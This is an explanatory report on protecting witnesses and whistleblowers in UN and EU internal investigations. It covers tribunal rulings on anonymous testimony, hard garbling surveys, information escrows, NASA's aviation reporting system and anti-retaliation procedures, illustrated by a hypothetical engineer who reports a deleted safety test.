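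In the EU, professional secrecy covers what OLAF learns in internal investigations. OLAF sends its final report and related documents to the institution where the person concerned works. If the facts could lead to criminal proceedings, OLAF also sends the information to national judicial authorities. Before drawing conclusions that name the person concerned, OLAF normally gives him a summary of the facts to comment on, which can reveal less about a witness than a full file.

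If OLAF has recommended judicial follow-up, he can later ask for the parts of its report that concern him, under Article 10(3b) of the European Union's regulation. The authorities that received the report have 12 months to object, and if none does, OLAF must release those parts. Article 10(3b) preserves the confidentiality rights of "whistle-blowers and informants" but does not mention witnesses. An engineer who went to OLAF voluntarily would thus have a clearer claim to confidentiality than one who waited for OLAF to call her, although the general secrecy rules cover both.

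### Anonymous evidence and the right to test it

An anonymous witness is harder to punish but harder to challenge. If the accused does not know who spoke against him, he cannot show that she was abroad that week or that she wanted his job. Tribunals have dealt with this conflict in different ways.

In the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2010-UNAT-087* (2010), Don Stanley Liyanarachchige, who worked for the UN mission in Côte d'Ivoire, challenged his dismissal for sexual exploitation. Police had raided several suspected illegal brothels, and OIOS interviewed women who said they had been forced into prostitution there. Two of them, whom the UN identified only as V01 and V03, picked him out from photographs as a client. Both had returned to the Philippines by the time of the UNDT hearing and did not testify, but the UNDT upheld the dismissal.

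The UNAT reversed because the charges rested only on anonymous statements. The UN may still use such statements in exceptional cases where the facts are hard to establish and would seriously harm the organization, and where the witness needs anonymity for her protection. It must also be possible to verify how investigators took the statement, and the accused must have an effective way to challenge it. Even then, anonymous statements cannot be the sole basis for discipline. The UN had to reinstate Liyanarachchige or pay him twelve months' salary.

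The UN Dispute Tribunal's *M'Bra v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2010) shows that an investigator's promise of anonymity carries little weight in court. The UN had dismissed M'Bra, a procurement officer with its mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for taking money from a company that supplied boats. Its case relied almost entirely on a confidential witness, CW-4, and on an undated index card of payments that CW-4 had produced. According to the investigators, CW-4 said that M'Bra had received $7,500, but the payments CW-4 described added up to $6,000. CW-4 also said that M'Bra owned one of the boats, which the investigators could not substantiate.

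The judge accepted that investigators may have good reasons to promise anonymity while gathering evidence. But a tribunal does not have to honour the promise. If the UN wants to protect a witness, it has to ask the tribunal for protective measures and justify them. Here the UN had given no satisfactory reason for hiding CW-4 even from the judge. He also found the evidence too inconsistent to rely on. He ordered the UN to reinstate M'Bra with back pay or pay him two years' salary instead.

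These two rulings should worry the engineer even if OIOS promises to keep her name secret. If the supervisor challenges his dismissal, the UN may have to choose between naming her and losing an important part of its case. If it withholds her name and loses, he could return as her boss. She is better protected if the test log and the drafts prove most of the case without her testimony, so a witness who wants to stay anonymous has good reason to tell investigators where the documents are.

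ILOAT has allowed organizations to withhold more. Its general rule, from 2003, is that the accused must have access to all the evidence on which a disciplinary decision rests. *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (Fishman, 2021) describes two later judgments that depart from this rule. The first, from 2016, concerned a man dismissed by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, for sexual harassment or unwelcome conduct towards 21 women. He saw neither the witnesses' names nor their full statements. All seven judges sat, as they do only in exceptional cases, and upheld the dismissal because the investigation report had described every incident in great detail and given him a real opportunity to dispute the evidence.

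Such detail made the process fairer to him, but it must also have removed much of the women's anonymity, because a man who had done what the report described would probably recognize many of them from the incidents. Withholding their names still hid them from other readers of the file.

The second judgment, from December 2020, concerned a manager whom the International Atomic Energy Agency had demoted for harassing someone he supervised. The agency's investigators withheld the witnesses' names from both him and the disciplinary board, and the board saw only a very brief summary of the witnesses' statements. ILOAT upheld the demotion because he had read the summary, heard about the statements in his interview and been able to answer them before the board. The agency's approach hid the witnesses' identities better than UNESCO's report did, but it left him and the board with much less evidence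 to test.

In 2018, Dhinakaran dismissed ILOAT's earlier acceptance of witness summaries as a one-off, a view that now looks wrong. Fishman worries that organizations will extend the practice from harassment to fraud and abuse of authority, and recommends that staff unions press for written rules on disclosure. The accused has a stronger right to learn the accuser's name, because ILOAT regards it as part of the allegation. The organization must normally disclose the name unless it can show that doing so could undermine the investigation.

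The UN Appeals Tribunal (UNAT) has since moved further towards open testing of evidence. In *Moïse Alain Nkoyock (Fils) v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), four people had accused their manager at the UN's drugs and crime office in Vienna of harassment. He said they were lying and asked for three other investigation reports that he believed would show their bias. The Secretary-General cited section 10.1 on confidentiality. The UNDT judge read the reports privately, gave him only the findings of two, and refused to hear witnesses. She then relied on all three reports to conclude that nobody was biased.

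The UNAT called this a breach of due process, because a tribunal may not decide a case on evidence that only one side has seen. It also said the accusers' matching accounts did not prove they were truthful, since people who collude also give matching accounts. When the accused says witnesses are lying, a judge will find it difficult "if not impossible" to decide without hearing and questioning them. The judges rescinded the sanctions and ordered the UN to repay his lost salary with interest, according to a United Nations summary.

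*Nkoyock* makes it more likely that a witness will have to repeat her account under cross-examination, where the Ethics Office's policy does not cover what she says. Judges can reduce her exposure a little. In one case before the UN Dispute Tribunal (2024), the witnesses testified by video, away from the accused, and the published judgment left out their names. The accused still knows who the witness is, even when these measures are used.

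An organization can also delay full disclosure. The United Nations' *2024-UNAT-1510, Mohamed Elmenshawy* (2024) summarizes a harassment case from the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in which the accused did not receive the full investigation report until the disciplinary process was over. The UNAT found no breach, because the letter inviting his response had been detailed and he got the report early in the tribunal proceedings. He could then cross-examine the witnesses. An accused in that position who accepts his penalty may never see the witnesses' full statements.

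The complainant, like the accused, may want to see the file and learn who the witnesses were. The administrative tribunal of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, held in Appeal No. 766/2024 that an alleged victim of harassment had a right to the investigation report after the organization decided to take no further action. The organization had to keep the witnesses anonymous and could supply a faithful summary of their statements.

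### Records that investigators may not see

The United Nations instruction bars investigators from the confidential records of the four offices that staff consult in confidence, including the Ethics Office and the Ombudsman, so a witness can seek advice from them before the interview without adding to the investigators' file. The bar covers only records that the office created or obtained in the proper course of its work.

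Investigators can use such records if the office or its staff are under investigation. They can also use records from three of the offices, though not the Ombudsman's, with written consent from either the staff member or the office. As the instruction is worded, the Ethics Office could release the engineer's record without asking her. ILOAT is stricter about medical records. According to Dhinakaran, it requires the person's own explicit consent before an organization shares them, even with internal bodies bound by confidentiality.

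The rule protects the records but not the facts in them. If the engineer tells the Ethics Office about the deleted test result, investigators cannot read the office's note of the conversation, but they can ask her about the result and she has to answer.

The Ombudsman's records are the best protected of the four, but that protection can also hurt her. Suppose she told the Ombudsman about the deletion a year before anyone investigated, and the supervisor now claims she invented the story after a bad appraisal. The Ombudsman's dated note would help prove him wrong, but investigators could not use it even if she asked them to. They could use a similar note from the Ethics Office once she consented in writing.

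## Collecting safety information without exposing the speaker

Confidentiality rules protect a witness only if everyone who holds her testimony follows them. Even then, the organization can expose her by acting on what she said. If auditors arrive at a laboratory two days after the engineer's interview, her supervisor can guess why they came without seeing the file. Economists, lawyers and aviation regulators have designed ways of collecting information that depend less on promises of confidentiality.

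### Why a predictable response silences witnesses

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models the problem as a game with three players. A principal, such as the head of an organization, wants to stop misconduct. An agent, such as a manager, may be misbehaving, and a monitor, such as someone on his team, can report him. The principal cannot verify what the monitor says, and the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

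If the principal investigates whenever the monitor complains and never otherwise, an investigation proves that she complained. The agent can then threaten to punish her if one begins, and if the threat keeps her silent, he never has to carry it out. A principal whose investigations follow complaints too closely therefore stops receiving complaints.

The solution is to make the principal's response reveal less about whether the monitor complained. In a hypothetical example, the principal investigates 80% of teams with a complaint and 20% of those without one. If the agent punishes the monitor after every investigation, complaining raises her risk of punishment by 60 percentage points instead of 100. The agent will also sometimes have to punish a monitor who stayed silent as he wanted.

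The drawback is that the principal ignores one complaint in five, which is hard to defend if the complaint is about a dangerous system. An organization could instead follow up every complaint, but it would then have to randomly investigate 40% of the teams that had not complained to keep the 60-point gap between the two investigation rates.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) draws two practical steps from the model. An organization should start with mild consequences and make individual reports less informative until people are willing to complain. It can then strengthen enforcement while keeping the reports just as uninformative.

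### Hard garbling

Hard garbling applies the same idea to survey answers. People answer a yes-or-no question where "yes" is the risky answer. The system records every "yes" correctly, but it also records a known share of the "no" answers as "yes". Anyone whose recorded answer is "yes" can therefore say that they answered "no" and the system changed it.

The organization can still estimate how many people really said "yes". Let g be the share of "no" answers that the system changes, p the true share of "yes" answers and q the recorded share. The recorded share consists of everyone who said "yes" plus a fraction g of everyone else:

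q = p + g(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose an organization asks 40 researchers whether anyone pressed them to change a safety result. It sets g, the chance that a "no" is recorded as "yes", at 0.2, and the system records 14 answers as "yes". Then q, the share of answers recorded as "yes", is 14/40, or 0.35. The estimated share who actually answered "yes", p, is (0.35 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.19, which is seven or eight people. The probability that a recorded "yes" is genuine is p/q, or about 0.54. If the list leaked, a manager who punished all 14 people would probably punish six or seven who had said "no".

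The estimate is rough. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is √(q(1 − q)/n) / (1 − g), where n is the number of people surveyed. Here that is about 0.09, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 37%, which is only weak evidence that anyone felt pressed.

With 400 people and the same shares, the standard error would fall to about 0.03. In a team of five it would be about 0.27, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Even if all five said "no", the system would record two or more "yes" answers about a quarter of the time.

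Boudreau and colleagues reduced this noise by fixing the number of automatic "yes" answers in advance, a method called blocked garbling. For the 40 researchers, the system would choose eight people and record "yes" for them whatever they said. If the organization wants to know only about these 40, so that garbling is the only source of error, blocking cuts the standard error from about 0.07 to about 0.03.

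But blocking also makes a leak more revealing. If exactly eight answers are automatic, at least six of the 14 recorded "yes" answers must be genuine. In a team of five with one automatic answer, two recorded "yes" answers prove that somebody complained. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that garbling each answer independently may be better where leaks are a serious concern.

Small teams have another problem that no garbling method removes. The figure of 0.54 holds only if the manager has no idea who is likely to complain. If the engineer's supervisor already thinks there is an even chance that she would report him, a recorded "yes" from her raises that probability to 83%. He has reason to suspect her because he told only her why he deleted the result, so garbling protects her least.

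A higher g would protect her better, but it would make the estimate noisier and put more people who said "no" on the list of apparent complainants. If the list leaked, those people could suffer retaliation for complaints they never made.

In randomized response, an older method that Warner proposed in 1965, the person answering does the randomizing. She might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it shows one or two, and otherwise tell the truth. Frightened people often ignore the die and say "no", which makes a "yes" incriminating again. With hard garbling, they cannot undo the protection this way, but they have to trust the organization to garble the answers as it promised.

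### The garment factory experiment

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from 112 production teams at two factories, outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to answer with a garbling rate of 20%.

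| Behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are large partly because very few people reported either when asked directly. In the comparison group of about 400 workers, only about six reported physical harassment. The percentage-point increases better show how many more people reported harassment.

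The researchers also tried two simpler ways of reassuring workers. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither clearly increased reporting on its own, but there were signs that they helped when combined with garbling, perhaps because garbling works only if people believe the interviewer's description of it.

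Reassuring wording does not seem to explain why the garbling group reported more. Interviewers told that group that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue". If this had simply made workers more trusting, they should also have reported more when interviewers later asked everyone directly whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave, another sensitive matter. The garbling group was no more likely than other workers to say "yes" to that question.

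Confusion does not seem to explain the result either. About 9% of the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted those workers' harassment answers as "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

A larger trial should help settle the question. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) planned to survey 5,377 workers and compare garbling rates of 1% and 20%, while giving everyone similar reassurances. To see whether garbling leads people to report things that did not happen, they also planned to ask about fatal accidents, which they can check against newspaper reports. They had already repeated the main result in a community survey and a pilot. The trial's registry entry (Boudreau, 2026), last updated in January 2026, lists no results.

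If a rate of 1% encouraged reporting as much as a rate of 20%, organizations could get much more precise data, but workers would have much less real protection. In the example of the 40 researchers, with the same true share of "yes" answers, about 96% of the recorded "yes" answers would be genuine. An organization that chose the lower rate would be relying on workers to overestimate their safety.

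Hard garbling still requires some trust in individuals. In the experiment, the interviewers heard every real answer, and one did not follow the procedure for entering the answers, so the researchers discarded all 101 of her interviews. Letting people type their own answers would remove the interviewer, but they would have to trust whoever ran the software.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to safety concerns. The garment workers were reporting harm to themselves. The researchers did not study witnesses, who, they note, risk the same retaliation as victims and may gain less from speaking. A staff member who feels pressed to change her own research findings is in much the same position as the workers, but one who sees a colleague's findings disappear is a witness.

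A survey of this kind produces a rate but does not show which test somebody altered or who ordered it. Because this evidence is uncertain, Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses, such as training or a more thorough annual review of a manager, and consider dismissal inappropriate. An organization worried about its safety results could repeat a random selection of tests, which would not single anyone out.

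Investigators would still have to interview people to learn what happened. They could ask the engineer how she had answered the survey, and the UN's duty to cooperate would require her to tell them. An organization that wanted garbling to protect its staff would therefore need a rule against asking that question.

### Information escrows

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a system in which people give sensitive information in full to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could deposit a complaint with instructions to send it to the authorities only if someone else accused the same person.

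An escrow aims to reduce what Ayres and Unkovic call the first-mover disadvantage. The first person to accuse a manager faces the manager's anger and other people's doubts alone, so several people may each be waiting for someone else to begin. An escrow lets them come forward together. Ayres and Unkovic also discuss using escrows for whistleblowing in companies and government.

Once the intermediary releases the complaints, investigators have names and details they can check. The complainants then become ordinary witnesses, and the accused may eventually learn who they are. But no complainant stands alone, and investigators can compare their accounts.

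An escrow does nothing for someone if no one else files a matching complaint. In the Bangladeshi factories, if one worker in a team reported sexual harassment under garbling, the chance that at least one other worker in the team also reported it was only 8%. The chance was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that escrows are unlikely to help when victims are so isolated.

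Their figures probably overstate the isolation because they come from an average of seven respondents per team, while the full teams averaged 53 workers. Under garbling, about 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment, which would mean about four people in a team of 53. Those four might not all accuse the same supervisor, since teams typically had two, but an escrow open to the whole team could find matches that the survey missed.

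Only the engineer heard the supervisor's explanation, so nobody else could report it. Her report could stay in escrow while the member states relied on a misleading test result. The intermediary could match reports about the same test instead of the same person, which would help if a colleague had noticed another problem with the test. It could also release urgent reports early, but then people would no longer know when their names might be disclosed.

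Waiting for several accusers may also change how offenders behave. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, modelled a system that pools accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence. When the punishment is severe, witness reports in their model carry almost no information and offences are frequent, because offenders act so that a second witness is less likely to have seen an offence if the first has. The model does not describe an escrow exactly, but a manager who knew that complaints needed a match would have a similar reason to avoid leaving two witnesses.

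An international organization would also have to make an escrow fit its rules. At the UN, a sealed complaint might not satisfy the duty to report misconduct. The intermediary would hold both names and accusations, so its files would need at least as much protection from investigators as the Ombudsman's files do.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In US aviation, people can report hazards to an agency that does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can report incidents they were involved in or saw.

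The system dates from 1975. According to Flying's *ASRS*, the crash of TWA Flight 514 showed that the industry had no way to share safety information. United Airlines had reported an earlier incident that foreshadowed the crash, but according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, a feature from a pilots' association, the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information. FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that the regulator gave the raw reports to NASA to keep everyone involved anonymous and so encourage more people to report.

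People who submit safety reports to NASA give their names at first. NASA's analysts remove the identifying details from each report and return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission. They then destroy the original, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod. The reports refer to airports as "ZZZ" to hide where an incident happened. NASA publishes its findings for the FAA, the industry and the public.

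FAA policy generally bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can also avoid a penalty by reporting it. To qualify, according to NASA (2021), the pilot must send the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he learned or should have learned of it. The FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years, and the incident must not reveal a lack of competence.

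Waiving the penalty protects a pilot more than use immunity would, because the waiver applies wherever the evidence comes from. If the FAA learns about his mistake from someone else, he can still avoid the penalty by showing proof that he submitted a report.

Once NASA has removed the names and destroyed the original, however, nobody can ask the reporter further questions. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also does not show how often something happens. The placeholder "ZZZ" could stand for any of many airports, but an organization with only one test site could not hide the location of an incident so easily.

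A rule like the FAA's covers only accidental violations, so it would not protect an engineer who knowingly signed a misleading safety report. If she had signed in good faith and learned a week later that a result had been deleted, she would have ten days to report it and avoid a penalty for her own mistake. That would give her a good reason to speak before an investigator called her.

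## How staff apply for protection from retaliation

Garbled surveys and escrows help a staff member only while her manager cannot tell that she spoke. If he finds out, she needs the organization to stop him from punishing her, or to undo the harm if he already has. At the UN she applies to the Ethics Office, which can send her claim for investigation and recommend a remedy but cannot order one. The EU's Staff Regulations create no such office, so EU staff complain to the institution that employs them and, if that fails, go to court.

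### Who and what the UN policy covers

The procedure comes from the United Nations' *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), a bulletin the Secretary-General issued in January 2017. It sets out each step in detail. The United Nations replaced it on 28 November 2017 with a revised version, which still applied in April 2026. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) describes the same main steps under the revised version.

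The January text covered interns, UN Volunteers and staff on any type of contract. According to the UN Ethics Office, the policy now also covers individual contractors and consultants. The policy therefore covers more people than the UN instruction's duty to cooperate, which applies only to staff. Employees of UN suppliers cannot use the procedure. For them, the January text contained only a warning that anyone who retaliates against them for reporting misconduct may face discipline.

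Retaliation means recommending, threatening or carrying out any direct or indirect harm to someone's employment or working conditions in order to punish, intimidate or injure that person for a protected activity. A threat is enough, so staff do not have to wait until they have lost their jobs to apply for protection.

The protected activities are reporting misconduct and cooperating with an authorized audit or investigation. A report can concern a breach of the rules by staff, an instruction to break them, or wrongdoing by anyone that would be manifestly harmful to the UN. It normally has to go to OIOS, the head of department, human resources or the UN's contact point for sexual abuse cases.

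Neither disagreeing with a management decision nor asking the Ombudsman for help is a protected activity. Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples objected in a team meeting when her supervisor deleted the failed safety test, but told nobody else. If he then took her off the project, the Ethics Office could not help her under this policy, although his conduct might break other rules.

Both activities require good faith, which the January text does not define. A report needs only a reasonable basis, so someone who turns out to be wrong can still qualify. Spreading unsubstantiated rumours is not protected, and giving intentionally false or misleading information is itself misconduct. A witness who hides part of what they know, as the UNAT found Joseph Brown had done, would therefore struggle to claim protection for the interview.

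### From request to decision

The Ethics Office can act before any retaliation happens. If OIOS thinks a report of wrongdoing has put a staff member at risk, it tells the Ethics Office, with the consent of the person who made the allegation. The Ethics Office then discusses preventive steps with the staff member and, if she agrees, can ask senior managers to monitor how others treat her. This procedure is designed for people who report misconduct, so a witness in someone else's case may have to approach the Ethics Office herself. She may also hesitate to let it contact her managers, because that could alert them to her testimony.

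A staff member has six months to ask for protection, counted from when she knew of the retaliation or threat or when, in the Ethics Office's opinion, she should have known of it. The Ethics Office then makes a preliminary review to decide whether she engaged in a protected activity and whether there is a prima facie case that the activity was "a contributing factor", even if not the main one, in the alleged retaliation or threat.

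The Ethics Office aims to finish this review within 30 days of receiving all the information it has requested. It reported meeting that target in every review it completed in 2025, but an applicant can wait much longer if a document is slow to arrive. Other UN offices must give the Ethics Office the records it asks for, except confidential OIOS records. They must also withhold the applicant's medical records unless she consents.

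If the Ethics Office finds no prima facie case of retaliation, it tells the staff member in writing and may suggest that she see the Ombudsman. It can also warn the head of department about a management problem. If it finds a prima facie case, it refers the matter to OIOS, which aims to report within 120 days. If OIOS may have a conflict of interest, the Ethics Office can recommend that the Secretary-General choose another investigator.

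It can also recommend interim measures to the Secretary-General while the investigation continues. These include suspending the disputed decision and, with her consent, moving her to another post or putting her on leave with full pay.

The burden of proof now shifts to the UN, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the protected activity. It must meet the same standard to dismiss someone. The shift helps the applicant because managers control most of the evidence about why they made a decision. Without it, she would have to prove a motive that her supervisor has reason to hide.

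The January text gives the UN a second defence, which is to show that nobody acted in order to punish, intimidate or injure the staff member. Suppose a manager removes a witness from a project because the rest of the team no longer trusts her. He would not have done so if she had stayed silent, but he could argue that he wanted the team to work well rather than to punish her. An organization that cares mainly about keeping witnesses willing to talk should probably drop this defence, since losing the project hurts her just as much whatever his motive.

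The Ethics Office reviews the OIOS report and decides whether retaliation occurred. If it did, the office can recommend that the UN cancel the retaliatory decision, reinstate the staff member or, if she asks, transfer her away from the person responsible. It can also refer that person to human resources for possible discipline, and the UN tells the staff member in confidence about any penalty.

The recommendation goes first to the head of her department, who has 30 days to respond in writing. If the Ethics Office is not satisfied with the response, it can take the matter to the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General has another 30 days and makes the final decision within the administration, so the employer decides whether to repair the harm its manager caused.

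### Review by the Ethics Panel and the tribunals

An applicant whose request fails the preliminary review has 30 days to ask for a second opinion from the Ethics Panel, which consists of the heads of the ethics offices of the UN Secretariat and of separately administered UN bodies. The director of the Secretariat's Ethics Office chairs the panel, so an alternate chair from another body reviews the Secretariat's cases. The alternate chair was the ethics adviser of UN Women in the first half of 2025 and the ethics director of the UN Development Programme in the second half.

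The alternate chair reviews the case afresh and can recommend sending it to OIOS, and the Ethics Office must follow that recommendation. The alternate chair works for a different organization but sits on the same panel as the director whose decision is under review. The panel held 11 formal sessions in 2025, so the two know each other well. Under the January text, only applicants who fail at the preliminary stage can get this review, not those whom the Ethics Office turns down after their cases have gone to OIOS.

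The tribunals cannot review recommendations by the Ethics Office or the alternate chair, because the policy does not treat them as administrative decisions. But a staff member can challenge what the administration does, or fails to do, about a recommendation the Ethics Office makes after an investigation, if this directly affects the terms of her employment.

A staff member can also bypass the Ethics Office and challenge the harmful decision itself as retaliatory. The UNAT normally expects her to prove an improper motive in such a challenge, so she may lose much of the benefit of the reversed burden of proof.

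### Reporting outside the UN

The January policy protects someone who reports misconduct outside the internal channels only if she meets three conditions:

- She has to make the report to prevent a serious danger to people's health and safety, real harm to the UN's work, or a breach of national or international law.
- She cannot use the internal channels, for one of three reasons. She has grounds to believe that the people she should report to will retaliate, they are likely to conceal or destroy evidence, or she has already reported the matter internally and the UN has not told her its status in writing within six months.
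- She accepts no payment or other benefit for the report.

The policy does not limit whom staff may tell, so a journalist, a prosecutor or a member state could qualify. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Staff can report directly to OIOS, so the UN can argue that an engineer who fears her supervisor and her department head still had a safe channel. The UN can also defeat the six-month ground with a letter stating that the matter is under review, even if nobody has acted on it.

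An engineer who wanted to warn a member state about the deleted test could probably show a threat to safety. But if she had never gone to OIOS, she would also need evidence that OIOS itself was likely to retaliate or conceal the evidence. If she had already gone there, she might have to wait six months while people used the equipment.

### What the 2017 reform changed

The UN adopted its first policy on retaliation in 2005, after the scandal over its oil-for-food programme in Iraq. According to the Government Accountability Project's *UN Issues Strengthened but Insufficient Whistleblower Protection Policy* (2017), rulings by the UN's tribunals then weakened the policy. In 2014 the UN Appeals Tribunal (UNAT) held, in effect, that the tribunals could not enforce the policy when the internal channels failed.

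The 2017 reform required the administration to make explicit decisions at set points, which staff could challenge before a tribunal. It also extended protection to people who report harmful wrongdoing by outsiders. Constantine Cannon's *United Nations to Increase Whistleblower Protections*, a law firm's blog post, adds that people who suffer retaliation would learn how the UN had disciplined those responsible. The Secretary-General also asked a working group to consider covering consultants and individual contractors, and the policy now covers them.

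The Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers, welcomed the reform but said it fell short because staff still had no access to arbitration outside the UN. US law had made such access a condition of paying the full American contribution. The policy also offered nothing to people who were already suffering retaliation. The organization wanted an outside inquiry into how the UN had applied the old policy, and especially into OIOS, which it accused of helping to retaliate against whistleblowers. OIOS still normally investigates the claims that the Ethics Office finds plausible.

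HR Voices' *UN policy still fails to protect whistleblowers* reports that Peter Gallo, a former OIOS investigator, concluded that the new policy would have made no substantive difference in past cases. It also objects that the Ethics Office can still choose which cases go forward. The alternate chair can now correct some of the office's mistakes, but the tribunals cannot, so the reform mainly benefits people the office has already decided to help.

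According to UN Today, staff know about both the duty to cooperate and the ban on retaliation, but this "does little to allay fears".

### The EU's rules

The EU's protection comes from the same Staff Regulations that oblige officials to report wrongdoing. Alemanno (2026), in *The EU’s Blind Spot on Staff Ethics*, notes that this legislation has not changed since 2014. Five of its articles matter here:

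- **Article 22a**, which contains the duty to report wrongdoing, also forbids institutions to harm officials for passing on such information if they acted reasonably and honestly.
- **Article 22b** protects officials who take the same information to certain other EU bodies.
- **Article 22c** requires each institution to have a procedure for complaints from staff about how it treated them after they reported.
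- **Article 24** requires the EU to assist staff whom others threaten, insult or attack because of their duties.
- **Article 90** is the general procedure for complaints about the employer's decisions, and staff must use it before they can go to court.

Articles 22a and 22b also apply to staff on temporary contracts. They cover people who communicate information about wrongdoing but do not separately mention answering investigators' questions. A witness can argue that answering OLAF's questions counts as communicating such information, but the UN policy is clearer because it explicitly covers cooperation.

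Under Article 22b, an official may take information to the presidents of the Commission, the Council, the Parliament or the Court of Auditors, or to the European Ombudsman. She must honestly and reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she must first have told OLAF or her own institution and given it time to act. OLAF or the institution sets that period and must tell her its length within 60 days. She need not wait if she can show that the period is unreasonable.

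The article does not cover journalists or national parliaments. *Whistleblower protection* (2026), a paper by the EU staff union Renouveau et Démocratie, argues that European human rights case law should protect public disclosure when the official channels do not work. An official who relied on this argument would find out whether a court accepted it only after she had spoken.

Article 22c leaves much of the detail to each institution, so the protection an EU employee gets depends partly on where she works. All of the institutions have had to introduce internal whistleblowing rules since January 2014, according to EU Reporter. The European Ombudsman (2015) closed an inquiry into the arrangements at nine institutions and adopted rules for her own staff. Agence Europe's *European Parliament strengthens its internal rules protecting whistleblowers* reported that the Parliament later revised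 its rules to let staff report anonymously if necessary.

The Commission's 2012 guidelines place the burden of proof in retaliation cases on whoever took the adverse measure, but the Staff Regulations do not. The guidelines give staff less security than a rule in legislation would, because the Commission wrote them and also decides complaints from its staff.

Alemanno argues more broadly that the EU has comprehensive ethics rules on paper but largely leaves the employing institution to apply them, with little independent scrutiny. He cites a 2019 audit by the European Court of Auditors, which found that almost 70% of staff knew little or nothing about how to report unethical conduct and that only about a third believed that people who report it are protected.

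### Why the Whistleblower Directive does not cover EU staff

In 2019 the EU adopted Directive 2019/1937, which sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Each member state must pass laws to carry it out, but it does not regulate how the EU institutions treat their own employees. The Staff Regulations already had whistleblowing rules for those employees, and the Directive's preamble leaves those rules in place. The Directive can still protect an EU official who reports wrongdoing she encountered in a work setting outside her EU job.

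EU staff therefore lack several guarantees. The Directive lets people choose whether to report inside their organization or to an outside authority, protects some public disclosures and reverses the burden of proof. A Commission official cannot rely on these rules against the Commission in the same way that an employee of a national ministry can rely on them in a national court. The Commission proposed the Directive and enforces it against member states. In March 2025, in cases the Commission had brought, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against five of them for failing to implement it on time.

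### The Commission's 2026 revision

The Commission is reviewing its whistleblowing guidelines to bring them closer to the Directive. In 2026, its human resources department sent a draft to staff representatives. The union Renouveau et Démocratie, in *The Draft Revision of the Whistleblowing Internal Rules Falls Drastically Short*, calls the draft a "thinly veiled reaffirmation of the status quo" and says that other EU institutions already protect their staff better.

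The union's most specific objection is to Article 6 of the draft, which it says allows staff to report to OLAF "for instance" if they think their superiors are involved or fear a breach of confidentiality. The Staff Regulations already let staff go to OLAF whenever they consider it useful. The union concedes that the draft does not formally require staff to report internally first, but argues that the examples make anyone who goes straight to OLAF seem to be accusing their superiors.

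The union also reports that some managers have recently claimed that staff have a legal duty to tell their superiors before they tell OLAF. If so, those managers could quote the examples to support their claim. The Commission could solve the problem by deleting the examples and stating that staff are free to choose whom to tell.

The union's other main demand is for an independent person to help whistleblowers from the first conversation to the end of any retaliation case. The union points to the Chief Confidential Counsellor, whom the Commission appointed to help staff who suffer harassment and who reports directly to a commissioner. About 300 people approached her in one year. The union wants her, or someone like her, to have a clear role in whistleblowing cases. It also wants the central administration to arrange transfers for people who need to escape a hostile workplace.

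On 29 April 2026, the European Parliament approved the Commission's accounts for 2024. In the accompanying resolution, *Discharge 2024* (2026), it noted that OLAF had received no reports from Commission staff who qualified as whistleblowers between 2021 and 2024. It regretted that the Commission had not said how many people had reported to their superiors or the Secretary-General instead. Without those figures, Parliament considered it impossible to assess whether the system was effective.

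The union says the resolution confirms that staff trust has collapsed, but Parliament did not go that far. Staff may have avoided OLAF out of fear, or they may have reported through other channels. Parliament asked for data on cases from 2021 to 2025, including the channel each person used, what the Commission did and the person's employment status. It also asked the Commission to align its guidelines with the Directive's standards.

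Parliament was more critical of how the Commission handled requests for help under Article 24, most of which had not led to an inquiry. That criticism came in a passage on harassment, so it is not direct evidence of how the Commission treats whistleblowers, though whistleblowers may also have to use Article 24.

The European Commission replied in its *Report on the follow-up to the discharge for the 2024 financial year* (2026), dated 25 June. It described the review of the guidelines as "ongoing" and promised to try to align them "as closely as possible" with the Directive. It also promised to make reporting channels better known, easier to use and more trusted, and to answer Parliament's specific requests later in the year. The Commission had therefore not adopted new rules by that date. Its new rules will not amend the Staff Regulations, which only the EU's legislators can change.

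### A contract that is not renewed

Suppose the engineer tells OIOS on 1 March why her supervisor deleted the test result. On 1 June she receives a letter saying that the UN will not renew her contract, which ends on 30 June. The letter cites a smaller budget.

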